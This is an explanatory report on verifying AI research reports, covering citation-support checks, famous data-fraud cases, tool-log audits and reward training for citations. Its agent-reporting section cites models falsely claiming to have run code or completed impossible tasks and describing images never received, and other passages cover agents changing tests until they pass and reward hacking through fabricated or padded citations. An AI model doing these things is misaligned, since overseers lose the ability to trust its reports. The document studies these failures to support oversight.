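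Human authors also overstate their sources, so a fair comparison would apply the same test to people and AI models. Singha Roy and colleagues cite one such comparison for summaries of scientific texts. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on about 4,900 summaries and found that the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly. This is evidence that people do better at this task, but it does not show how often citations in human-written journals are unsupported.

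### What a support check costs

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues paid their annotators $25 an hour. They needed about 80,000 support checks and used an AI grader because doing them by hand would have cost too much. If a check takes five minutes, which is a guess, doing all 80,000 by hand would have cost about $167,000. At the same rate, the manager's forty checks would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and cost $83.

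Five minutes is enough to search an article for a number, but not to read it. In the smoothing study, the cited documents averaged about 15,000 tokens, or 11,000 words, which takes 45 minutes to read. Reading all forty sources would take 30 hours, nearly twice as long as the chemist's review in the earlier example.

An AI grader would process about 600,000 tokens to read the same forty sources. At the late-2025 prices Forethought assumed, that costs between 20 cents and tens of dollars. Small models built only for this task are even cheaper, and *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that they match large graders at judging whether a source supports a claim.

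How far to trust a grader is harder to say, because its agreement with people varies from study to study.

| Study | Human check | Agreement with the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | 200 citations | 90.5% |
| Walters and colleagues | 194 answers the grader had passed | 93% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 100 citations | Correlation of 0.62 |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | 73 conclusions, scored 1 to 5 | 56% exact, 93% within one point |

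In the last row, two people agreed exactly only 58 per cent of the time, so the poor result is partly due to the task itself.

Suppose a grader catches 90 per cent of unsupported citations and passes 90 per cent of good ones. If 12 of the forty citations are unsupported, the grader will flag about 14, of which 11 are unsupported, and miss one. The manager can recheck the flagged citations in 70 minutes instead of checking all forty in 200. If only one citation is unsupported, the grader will flag about five, and at least four of those will be false alarms.

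Walters and colleagues used a grading method that suits a non-expert. The grader could not fail an answer, and to pass one it had to copy out the supporting words from the source. A program then checked that those words were in the source. Any answer that didn't pass both steps went to a person. The manager could do the same and read forty short passages instead of forty articles.

### How many of the forty would fail

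The table applies several of the measured rates to the water report, assuming that every source exists.

| What counts as a failure | System | Rate | Expected among 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page contradicts the answer | GPT-5.6 Luna, live search | 2.6% | 1 |
| The page does not give enough evidence | Perplexity Deep Research | 9.8% | 4 |
| | OpenAI Deep Research | 22.0% | 9 |
| The claim is missing or from another context | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 5 |
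| | All ten CiteTrace models | 30.6% | 12 |
| The facts are contradicted, absent or uncertain | Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.2% | 9 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 21 |

It is reasonable to plan for about ten failures, with perhaps one outright contradiction, though the true number could easily be 4 or 20. Failures also tend to cluster in the same answers. In CiteTrace, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 12.7 citations per answer, and 13.1 per cent of them failed. If failures were independent, about 83 per cent of its answers would contain at least one, but only 63 per cent did, partly because some answers have few citations. A report whose first ten citations all support their claims is therefore probably better than average.

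If ten of the forty citations fail at random, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one of the five that the conclusion depends on will fail. The manager should check those five by hand, whatever result an automated grader gives.

An unsupported citation is much weaker evidence against the whole report than a fabricated one. Ten CiteTrace models answered a question about vitamin A in fish oil, and all reached the same conclusion, although the share of their citations that failed ranged from none to all. If the manager rejected every report with an unsupported citation, they would accept only about one in 200 forty-citation reports, even from a system whose citations failed just 12.3 per cent of the time. It makes more sense to ask the AI for a better source for each failed citation that matters, and to check the replacement the same way.

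## Which exposes invented data and events, expert reading or outside records?

An AI can replace a bad citation with a better one, but that won't help if the data behind the claim never existed. The best evidence on how invented data are exposed comes from discredited human research. In the four cases below, well-known experts praised the work or found reasons to set their doubts aside. Outside records provided the main evidence against three of the four, though a sceptical reader had often worked out which record to check.

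### Guns in early America

In *Arming America* (2000), the Emory University historian Michael Bellesiles argued that few Americans owned guns before the 1850s. His most striking evidence came from probate inventories, which list a dead person's possessions. He reported guns in about 15 per cent of inventories from 1765 to 1790. In *Fall from Grace*, Lindgren (2002) reported that every other count of early inventories he could find gave between 40 and 79 per cent.

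An earlier article with much of the same data had won a prize as the best article of 1996 in the *Journal of American History*. The book received admiring reviews and, in April 2001, the Bancroft Prize, a leading award for American history. Lindgren noticed that the people who knew most about early guns or about statistics were the most sceptical. A group of historians who discussed how the article had got through peer review concluded that the journal had probably not asked any of the experts among them to review it. The praise is therefore weak evidence of what well-chosen reviewers would have found.

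Readers could have found that Bellesiles's national average was impossible. It was 14.7 per cent, but his figure for 1,200 frontier inventories was 14.2 per cent and every other region was above 14.7. The further a region was above the national average, the fewer inventories it could have contributed. Lindgren calculated that sixteen Southern counties could have contributed only about 200 over 26 years, when one large county would have produced more than that in a few years. The problem would have been fairly obvious if the journal had made Bellesiles publish his sample sizes.

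The outside check was simpler. Bellesiles said he had counted inventories from the 1850s at the San Francisco Superior Court. Between July and September 2001, Lindgren asked librarians and genealogists about them, and they knew of no surviving inventories from those years. The court said the 1906 earthquake and fire had destroyed them. Bellesiles then said he had found some in neighbouring Contra Costa County. Lindgren went through those files and found over a hundred documents identifying them as Contra Costa estates, and no petitions to San Francisco's probate court. The archive did not receive the files until 1998, but Bellesiles said he had read them there in 1993.

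Emory asked three historians from other universities, Katz, Gray and Ulrich, to investigate. They sent a research assistant to the Massachusetts archives, as they describe in *Report of the Investigative Committee in the matter of Professor Michael Bellesiles* (2002). She found that Boston's inventories for 1858 were not detailed enough to count guns. In Plymouth County, 9 of 100 inventories listed a gun, while Bellesiles gave 19.2 per cent for the rural northern coast.

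The committee could not prove that he had invented the California data. It did find falsification in his main table, partly because he admitted leaving out more than 900 inventories from 1774 that showed too many guns from a column labelled "1765–1790". He resigned. Emory Magazine (2003) reports that Columbia University withdrew the prize in December 2002 and that the publisher stopped printing the book.

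Most of Bellesiles's footnotes on militias would have passed a check that the sources existed. Katz and colleagues found the footnotes "both extensive and accurate", but he had often misread the records. He wrote that 57 per cent of Connecticut's troops in 1746 had no guns, but the surviving returns show that 368 of 456 men were armed. Lindgren thought Bellesiles had reversed a figure for a company in which 57 per cent were armed. Katz and colleagues traced the error to a letter about a company in which 57 men lacked guns, so Lindgren had misread the source too.

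### The canvassing study

In December 2014 the journal *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and Donald Green, a prominent political scientist. It reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters more supportive of same-sex marriage, and that the change lasted for months. Healy (2015), in *Fake Science, Real Consequences*, quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who at the time called the differences "huge", since opinions are hard to change, and then suggested a possible explanation. Good Authority's *Fake study on changing attitudes* later said that researchers can "come up with stories for anything".

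David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who were planning a similar study, also had doubts. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) gives a dated account. In early 2015, Broockman and Kalla noticed that far more people had agreed to take part in LaCour's study than they expected, and that the voters' answers hardly varied between surveys. They put these doubts aside and started a pilot study, which got a much lower response rate.

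On 15 May they contacted the survey firm they believed LaCour had used, hoping to learn its method. The firm had never heard of the project or of the employee they asked for, and said it couldn't have done much of the work described. (Broockman had called the same firm in 2013 to ask about running such a survey himself, but he had not mentioned LaCour.)

They went back to the data that day and found several more problems. Voters had rated their feelings towards gay people from 0 to 100, and the changes in those ratings followed a perfect bell curve, without one odd response among thousands. The next day they compared the first round of answers with a national survey from 2012. At every possible rating, the share of people who had given that rating or a lower one differed by at most 0.9 percentage points between the two datasets. For other surveys that asked the same question, the largest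 difference from LaCour's data was between 17 and 28 points. Even the Californians in the 2012 survey differed from his participants by 6 points. LaCour's participants were supposed to be volunteers from Los Angeles County, so they should not have matched the whole country that closely.

This last comparison used both expertise and an outside record. Broockman and colleagues stress that no single irregularity was conclusive, but the match with the national survey explained most of the others, because someone could have produced the dataset by adding random noise to that survey. Green asked *Science* to retract the paper on 19 May.

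The journal retracted the paper on 28 May, without LaCour's agreement. *Editorial retraction* (McNutt, 2015) begins with two reasons based on outside facts. LaCour's lawyer had confirmed that participants did not receive the payments the paper described, and the paper's statement about who sponsored the research was false.

### Surgisphere's hospitals

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, to more deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19. Surgisphere, a small American company, supplied the data, which it said came from hundreds of hospitals. The World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug.

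James Watson was working on another trial, which a regulator suspended within hours. In Swan's interview *Major research papers retracted over data controversy* (2020), Watson says his team first objected to the statistics because the study had not properly adjusted for how ill the patients were. They also found it odd that a worldwide study had only four authors, thanked nobody and named no countries. These were good reasons for doubt, but a real study can also have poor statistics and a short author list.

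Watson sent his concerns to Gelman, and a commenter on Gelman's widely read blog pointed out that the study had more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. RACGP's *Questions over WHO decision to pause global hydroxychloroquine trial* reports 73 deaths in the study and 67 in Johns Hopkins University's national data. StatsChat (2020) found a larger gap in hospital cases, with 609 in the study by 14 April and 263 reported nationally four days earlier. An Australian specialist then asked the main hospitals treating Covid-19 patients, and none had heard of Surgisphere.

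Surgisphere said the discrepancy arose because it had listed an Asian hospital under Australia, and *The Lancet* published a correction. Comparing totals could not rule out this explanation, but the company could not explain away the hospitals' denials as easily. Watson's team then checked an earlier Surgisphere paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which included about 350 patients from three Turkish hospitals up to 15 March. Doctors at one of Istanbul's largest referral hospitals told the team that their hospital had seen its first patient on 9 March and its second on 16 March.

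Both journals retracted the papers in early June. According to The Scientist's *Lancet Retracts Surgisphere's Study on Hydroxychloroquine*, three of the *Lancet* paper's four authors withdrew it because they could not complete an independent audit of the data. Nobody outside the company has shown how it produced the figures.

The retraction did not mean that hydroxychloroquine worked. *COVID-19 therapeutics* notes that researchers running a large British trial announced on 5 June that the drug had not reduced deaths among hospital patients.

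### The unnamed laboratory

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper on AI and scientific discovery. It reported that, among 1,018 scientists at an unnamed company, those given an AI tool discovered 44 per cent more materials. Two eminent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and Autor told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had been "floored".

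In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked them how the tool worked, and how a laboratory he had not heard of could have achieved such gains. They took the questions to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. On 16 May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Toner-Rodgers had left the university by then.

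MIT cited student privacy and did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing contract, a call to the company or something in the data convinced it. The public evidence favours expert reading, as long as the reader knows the right subject. The alarm came from someone who knew what a materials laboratory does, not from the economists, who knew how to assess the statistics.

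### How long the checks took

| Case | Outside fact | From publication to the check | From the check to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellesiles | San Francisco's inventories no longer existed | About 5 years from the article, 10 months from the book | About 16 months until he lost the prize |
| LaCour | The survey firm did not know the project | 5 months | 13 days until retraction |
| Surgisphere | Australian hospitals had supplied no data | About 1 week | About 1 week until retraction |
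| Toner-Rodgers | Not published | Unknown | MIT disowned the paper about 6 months after it appeared |

The decisive enquiries took far less time than the work had spent in print. Lindgren made some phone calls and sent some emails over two months, and Broockman and Kalla needed an afternoon. Most of the delay came before anyone enquired, because editors and prize committees had assumed that the data were real. A surprising result should therefore prompt a call to the supposed source of the data, even if the reader can think of an explanation for the result.

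Expert reading still mattered, because nobody can look up everything. *Arming America* had over 120 pages of notes, and specialists knew to check its low gun counts first. An overseer without that knowledge can pick the claims the conclusion depends on and ask who else would know if they were false.

### Errors visible on the page

Readers can detect some fraud and many mistakes from a paper's own numbers. The best-known method, which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced in *The GRIM Test* (2017), finds averages that are impossible for the stated sample size. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

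Suppose the AI's water report states that 28 residents rated the taste of the new water from 1 to 7, in whole numbers, and that the average was 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. 28 times 3.47 is 97.16, so the closest possible totals are 97 and 98. But 97/28 is 3.46 to two decimal places, and 98/28 is 3.50. No set of 28 whole-number ratings has an average that rounds to 3.47, so either the average or the number of residents is wrong.

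With 28 people, an average can have only 28 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99, so one made up at random would fail the test 72 per cent of the time. That rate falls as the sample grows, and from 100 people upwards the test can't reject any average given to two decimals. The test also works only for whole-number data. If each person answers several questions and the paper averages the answers, the checker has to multiply the number of people by the number of questions.

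Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 of the 260 psychology articles they examined, and about half of those 71 had at least one impossible average. They requested the data for 21 articles and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. Most such errors are probably innocent, since a typing mistake or a participant who skipped a question can produce one.

The method also helped to end Brian Wansink's career at Cornell University. In *Statistical heartburn* (2017), Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nick Brown reported about 150 inconsistencies in four papers from his laboratory on diners at a pizza buffet. They worked from the published text, without the data. The following year Cornell found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, and he resigned.

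GRIM is a content check that an accountant or a program can do. It would miss a forger who invents a whole dataset and calculates the averages correctly, which an AI with a spreadsheet can also do. LaCour had posted individual responses for nearly 12,000 people, and any average calculated from them would have passed.

### Why these cases cannot give detection rates

We know only about frauds that some check caught. If outside records exposed 30 of 40 known frauds, they exposed three-quarters of the known cases. Their share of all frauds could be anywhere from nearly zero to three-quarters, because nobody knows how many remain hidden.

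The known cases also leave out some successes of expert reading. A reviewer who finds the data implausible and recommends rejection may stop a fraud without anyone hearing of it, so public scandals mostly involve papers that reviewers had already approved. The known cases leave out some failures of outside records too, because a fraud backed by a well-doctored record may never be discovered.

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching fish twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same method can estimate how many frauds remain hidden. Suppose reading exposed 20 frauds and records exposed 30, with 10 in both groups. Records then caught half of the frauds that reading caught. If the two methods worked independently, records also caught about half of all frauds, so the total is about 60, of which about 20 remain hidden.

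But the methods are not independent. Watson's team turned to the Australian hospitals because they doubted the data, and Broockman and Kalla went back to the data because of the survey firm's answer. Both methods therefore catch the same frauds more often than they would by chance, so the calculation underestimates how many frauds remain hidden. A proper comparison would involve planting false datasets among real ones and giving different checkers only the text, only the records, or both.

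### When an AI agent reports what it did

An AI agent can invent events as well as sources, for instance by claiming that it ran a test or read a file. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published conversations with an early version of OpenAI's o3 model that could not run code. The model repeatedly claimed to have run code, in one case on a laptop. When a user pointed out that a number it had supposedly tested was not prime, it blamed a copying mistake. A list of the model's tools was enough to show that it had not run the code.

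OpenAI measured similar behaviour by giving models coding tasks it had made impossible. According to its system card for GPT-5 (a report on testing before release), o3 misreported its work on 47 per cent of these tasks, and GPT-5 on 17 per cent.

Another test asked about images that the researchers had removed from the prompt. The o3 model confidently described them 86.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the essay, but both figures match the system card. The essay also reports that in an outside evaluator's test, the later GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29 per cent of attempts.

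These tests were designed to make the models fail, so the rates should be much lower in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that 4.8 per cent of o3's answers and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's in real conversations were deceptive in some way.

A false report can begin with the software that supplies documents to the model. If a scanned contract has no readable text, the software may pass the model an empty document without an error message, and the model may then write a summary based on the file name. Hetzscholdt recommends that systems report what the model received. A user who saw "0 of 60 pages delivered" would know immediately that the summary was worthless.

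### Checking the claim against the log

A *tool log* lists each action an agent took through its software, with the time, the input and the result. Suppose an agent reports that it fixed a program and that all the tests passed. The overseer finds the log entry for the test run, checks that it came after the last change to the program, and reads the result. This takes a minute or two and requires no programming skill, and a script can check every such claim.

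| Agent's claim | What the log can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tests passed | Whether they ran after the last change, and with what result | Whether they would have failed if the program were wrong |
| It read the contract | How much of the text reached the model | Whether the summary is fair |
| It ran the corrosion model on the town's pipes | Which data and settings it used, and the output | Whether the model suits old lead pipes |
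| It found no contrary studies | What it searched for and which results it opened | Whether a better search would have found some |

The log settles these questions only if it is complete and the agent cannot edit it, which is where signed records help.

An overseer with hundreds of agents will probably ask another AI to read the logs, which adds a source of error. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether an agent has entered the right value in a tool call, such as a rental car's ID number. To save space, systems often give judges only part of a log. In one example, all four judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of a search result and rejected the correct number, which appeared almost 3,000 characters in.

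Ma and colleagues then put the correct value either in the part of the log that the judges could see or in the part that was cut off, and left a wrong value visible both times. They measured how often each judge scored a correct value above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The four judges did so between 92 and almost 100 per cent of the time when the correct value was visible, but only 40 to 49 per cent of the time when it was hidden. Three of the judges could also read the full log, and their rates then rose to at least 98 per cent.

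Choosing extracts that contain the agent's value is just as risky. When Ma and colleagues added such extracts for 59 wrong values, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of the values, while the largest judge accepted only two. A manager who searches the log for the figure on page 14 could likewise find it under the wrong run.

They addressed this by having another model read the whole log, without seeing the agent's value, and write down what the value should be. With that note, all four judges scored above 98 per cent on the test with the hidden value. The manager can do the same by finding the right run in the log and writing down its result before turning to page 14.

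### Whether the test was a good one

A log can prove that a test ran and passed even if the test could never have failed. An agent might write a test that checks only that the program starts, or keep changing a failing test until it passes. The log would show the changes, but someone has to judge whether they were justified.

Programmers can measure how good a test is by adding errors to a program and counting how many the test catches, a method called *mutation testing*. Suppose a correct program always passes, and the overseer initially thinks the agent's program is as likely to be right as wrong. If the test catches four of ten planted errors, and real errors are about as easy to catch, a wrong program passes 60 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the overseer's confidence from 50 per cent to about 63 per cent. If the test catches nine of the ten, a pass raises it to about 91 per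 cent.

The planted errors may be easier to catch than the agent's real ones, so these figures could be too high. The manager can test the corrosion model in a similar way by running it on towns that have already changed their disinfectant and comparing its predictions with the lead levels they measured. A chemist should help choose the towns, because good predictions for towns with new plastic pipes would be little help to a town with old lead pipes.

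## Does training models to pass anchor checks make them more truthful?

Developers can also use anchor checks during training, so that a model learns to write answers that pass. Experiments suggest that this makes citations more accurate. Answers became correct more often too, most clearly when the training also rewarded correct answers, which requires someone to know them in advance.

### How a check becomes a reward

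In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers the same question several times, a person or program scores each answer, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common version, called GRPO, compares each score with the average for that question. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the model learns to write more like the first, but if all four score 0, it learns nothing from them because none is better than the average.

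A developer training a model to write reports like the water utility's could reward it if citation 17 leads to a real article, if the article supports the sentence that cites it, or if the report's conclusion is right. A program can check whether the article exists, but a grader has to judge whether it supports the sentence, and scoring the conclusion requires someone who already knows whether lead would rise.

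Training may not need to reward a model for citing sources that exist. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to work out which paper an author cited in a given passage. The model has to choose from papers its search has found in an index, so it can't invent a paper, though it can still pick the wrong one.

Many rewards combine several checks, and the weights determine how much a model earns when it fails one of them. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) scores citations as 0.6 times support plus 0.4 times format, so a report whose citations are perfectly formatted but support none of its claims would still get 0.4. Its grader also counts a statement as fully supported if the source backs "most" of it. *S³-R1* (2026) averages the correctness of the answer with the share of the necessary documents that the model found. A model that finds all of them but answers wrongly still earns 0.5, so that training doesn't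 discourage good searching.

### GopherCite

In 2022 the AI laboratory DeepMind built GopherCite, a model that backs each answer with a quotation from a web page. The software let the model quote only words that appeared on the page, so it could not misquote (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*).

People judged the rest, marking an answer *plausible* if it was a reasonable reply to the question and *supported* if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers. A second model learned to predict these choices from about 33,000 rated pairs, and its predictions served as the reward. This reward model was given the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it could not lower an answer's score for leaving out an exemption in the sentence after the quotation.

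The table shows how often people found an answer both plausible and supported. The short questions came from Google searches and the longer ones from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

| Version | 115 short questions | 121 requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on good examples, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| After reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
| Best of 16 or 64 answers, chosen by the reward model | 80% | 67% |
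| The same, declining about 30% of questions | Over 90% | Over 80% |

Most of these figures are uncertain by 6 to 8 points. Reinforcement learning added about ten points, but choosing the best of many drafts added more. On the short questions, the best result came from the version without reinforcement learning, perhaps because that training had made the drafts too similar. The system answered "I don't know" whenever the reward model scored its best draft below a threshold.

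Menick and colleagues also tried TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. People rated 59.3 per cent of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent truthful and informative. The original model, which cited nothing, managed 21.2 per cent. On truthfulness alone, the score actually fell from 31.0 to 22.4 per cent, while the share of informative answers rose from 82.2 to 96.9. (The version they tested used the reward model to choose among drafts, without reinforcement learning.)

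When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A search is unlikely to find a page explaining that the drink does not make wings grow, so the model had text to quote only for the false answer. Menick and colleagues conclude that quoting evidence is only one part of making a model truthful. They also warn that a quotation can come from a study that others failed to replicate.

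OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, also learned from human preferences to support its answers with quotations. It wrote its own search queries, whereas GopherCite passed the user's question straight to Google. WebGPT could combine several supported claims in one answer, and people rated the answer as a whole, so its scores are not comparable with GopherCite's.

### Did better citations come with better answers?

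In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write research reports. The model was first trained to imitate GPT-5's work. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it mainly for meeting a checklist, which another model wrote for each question using search results. It was also rewarded for format, searching and citations.

On questions about scientific literature, reinforcement learning raised citation precision (how often citations support their claims) by 25.2 points and citation recall (how many claims have such support) by 20.0. Coverage rose by 11.0 points and relevance by 7.8 on the same test, but neither measures truth directly. On three sets of short questions with known answers, average accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. This gain is much smaller, but the tests are too different to compare closely.

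The citation reward may not explain much of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues split one training run in two and switched off the citation reward in one branch, both branches performed about equally well. In the main run, they switched it off after 650 steps because it had stopped helping. But they switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped, so the reward may be needed occasionally to maintain that performance.

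Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, give better evidence on whether citation rewards affect correctness. Their training questions are puzzles that combine about ten facts and have a known short answer. The reward is

R = (1 − α)C + αCS,

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. S is the share of the facts that the cited pages support, divided by the highest share among the model's answers to that question. A fact counts only if it connects to the final answer. The weight α is normally 0.3, so a right answer with no support earns 0.7, and one with half as much support as the best earns 0.85. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are.

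The table gives the average accuracy of their four-billion-parameter model on four sets of difficult search questions.

| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 30.3% |
| Right answers only | 28.7% |
| Right answers, plus support (α = 0.3) | 36.6% |
| The same, with more weight on support (α = 0.5) | 32.4% |
| Support counts even if unconnected to the answer | 31.9% |
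| Wrong answers also earn points for support | 27.1% |

These tests allowed the model to work through twice as much text as in training. With the limit used in training, rewarding only right answers did raise accuracy, from 22.8 to 27.8 per cent. But it also taught the model to guess from the last few clues without checking the others.

Support and correctness both rose under the mixed reward. On questions that every version of a larger model answered correctly, the cited pages supported 6.2 of about ten facts before reinforcement learning, 5.3 after training that rewarded only right answers, and 6.6 after training with the mixed reward.

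Accuracy was lowest when wrong answers could also earn points for support. If all the model's answers to a hard question are wrong, the one with the best citations scores above their average, and the model learns to write more like it. This is a serious problem when training a model to write reports like the water utility's, because nobody has the right answer, so support points can't be limited to correct reports. A developer could train on puzzles and hope that the habits carry over to reports. The same models also wrote better-rated research reports, which is some evidence that they do, but the ratings covered qualities such as insight and readability, not whether the conclusions were true.

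A method can also produce better citations but less correct answers. *C²-Cite* (2026) reports that Front, a reinforcement learning method, had the best citation scores of the earlier methods it compared. But on the Reddit questions, Front's answers were less correct than those of another method with weaker citations.

### What models do to pass

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tests whether fabricated citations fit this description, using 900 questions and twelve versions of openly available models. Three were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other nine had been trained further to be useful assistants.

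Asking the assistants for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34 to 74 per cent. Asking them for a longer answer instead raised it to about 45 per cent, so length explains only part of the increase. In the three base models, asking for citations reduced the share from 9 per cent to under 1 per cent, but these models seldom cited anything. A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more citations when asked for them.

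This looks like reward hacking, but Naboulsi concludes that it is unproven, because the assistants may just be following the instruction to cite something. The timing is also evidence against rewards as the main cause, since most of the increase had appeared by the end of the first stage of further training, in which models imitate example answers and receive no reward.

Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer that used surface features, such as the number of citations, and could not look anything up. It rated the assistant's answer higher than the base model's in 86 per cent of pairs, largely because the assistant cited more. Training a model on that score would probably make it pad its citations, but Naboulsi did not test this.

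The table separates what researchers have observed from what they or others only expect.

| Worry | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Padding with extra citations | A scorer that looks nothing up prefers longer lists | Models would cite many pages to raise their reward; Zhang, Lv and colleagues count at most 20 as a precaution |
| Support for irrelevant facts | Models learned this when unconnected facts earned points | |
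| Easy, quotable claims | GopherCite quoted slogans and fiction as fact | Models would avoid true claims that are hard to quote |
| Copying | Shao and colleagues name word-for-word copying as a way to raise citation precision, but give no rate | Copying would replace analysis |
| Agreeable sources | None of these experiments measured it | Models would leave out studies that disagree |

The last worry matters most for the water report because a support check cannot detect a missing study. A reward for support also does not depend on whether the source suits the subject. In CiteTrace, the models with the best-supported citations tended to use less suitable sources.

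### Random audits

Developers could reply that these problems come from checks that are too shallow, and that checking a random sample more deeply would remove the reward for cheating. Suppose a citation earns one point for passing a quick lookup, and a grader reads one source in ten in full. An unsupported citation earns its point nine times out of ten, so the penalty for failing the full reading must exceed nine points for such citations to lose points on average.

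In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested an audit of this kind, aimed at agents that search to earn a reward and then ignore the results. After each search, their agent has to state whether the results helped and cite the ones that did. It gains one point for a valid citation and loses one for an invalid citation.

The software then picks one search at random. If the agent called the results helpful, the software replaces the cited text with something unrelated and measures how likely the agent now is to call the results helpful. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent receives a reward of 0.7. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the software inserts a passage that looks relevant, and the agent receives a larger reward if it becomes more likely to call the results helpful. The agent also receives a reward for its answer, which depends at first mostly on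 whether the cited evidence supports the answer and later mostly on whether the answer is right.

On all seven sets of test questions, this agent was 4 to 11 points more accurate than one with the same search tools and ordinary rewards. Auditing two searches per answer instead of one improved the final result, and removing the reward for evidence that supports the answer often made training collapse. But the audit tests only whether the agent's assessment of a source depends on the text, so an agent could pass every audit by recognising unrelated text and still answer from memory.

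Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planted-words test as an audit during training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. They have not tested this penalty, but they found that training that rewarded only right answers and search steps did not detectably improve citation behaviour.

Simply letting a model check its own links before answering, as in the URL study, can remove most dead ones without any further training.

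### Rewards for declining to answer

A model that gets no reward for saying it doesn't know will score better by guessing. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer to a short question, 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A model maximises that reward by guessing whenever it has more than a 10 per cent chance of being right, which is far too low a threshold for advice about lead in drinking water.

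A penalty for wrong answers would make the model more cautious. If a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −w, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)w on average. Guessing is then better than declining only if p is above w/(1 + w). That threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1 and 90 per cent for a penalty of 9.

GopherCite's results show that declining some questions can make the remaining answers better, but its developers added the threshold for declining after training, so the results do not test the effect of rewarding a model for declining. Prompts can also change how often models cite sources, without any training. When Naboulsi told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68 to 32 per cent.

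## Do people and AI judges decide better when sources are checked?

Training and automatic checks can give an overseer better citations, but someone still has to read them and decide. People seldom open citations, and they tend to trust an answer more when it has them, even if they haven't opened them. Reading the evidence helps both people and AI judges, though an incomplete record or a genuine quotation used selectively can mislead both.

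### How often people open the sources

Google puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results, with links to the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 900 American adults browsed the web in March 2025, only about 1 per cent of their visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source it cited. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three links and collected them in April, when some of the summaries could have changed. Google objected to an earlier report of the same data, calling the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*.

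People check few sources even when their task is to judge accuracy, not just in ordinary searches, most of which don't matter much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. Students checked ChatGPT's references most often, resting the mouse on them about 22 per cent of the time and clicking them about 12 per cent of the time. Researchers using Asta, an AI tool for scientific literature, clicked a link in at least 15 per cent of one type of report, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), though some were probably looking for papers to read, not checking a claim.

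People say they are more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95 per cent said they verified answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common methods. The two results can both be true, since someone who opens one source in a hundred does verify some of the time. In interviews, users told Warren and colleagues that checking takes effort and that they would like an excerpt from the source beside the claim, much as Raemon proposes.

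### What a citation does to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For nearly half of those who saw citations, the software took them at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations significantly more, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Even random citations increased trust, though by less than relevant ones.

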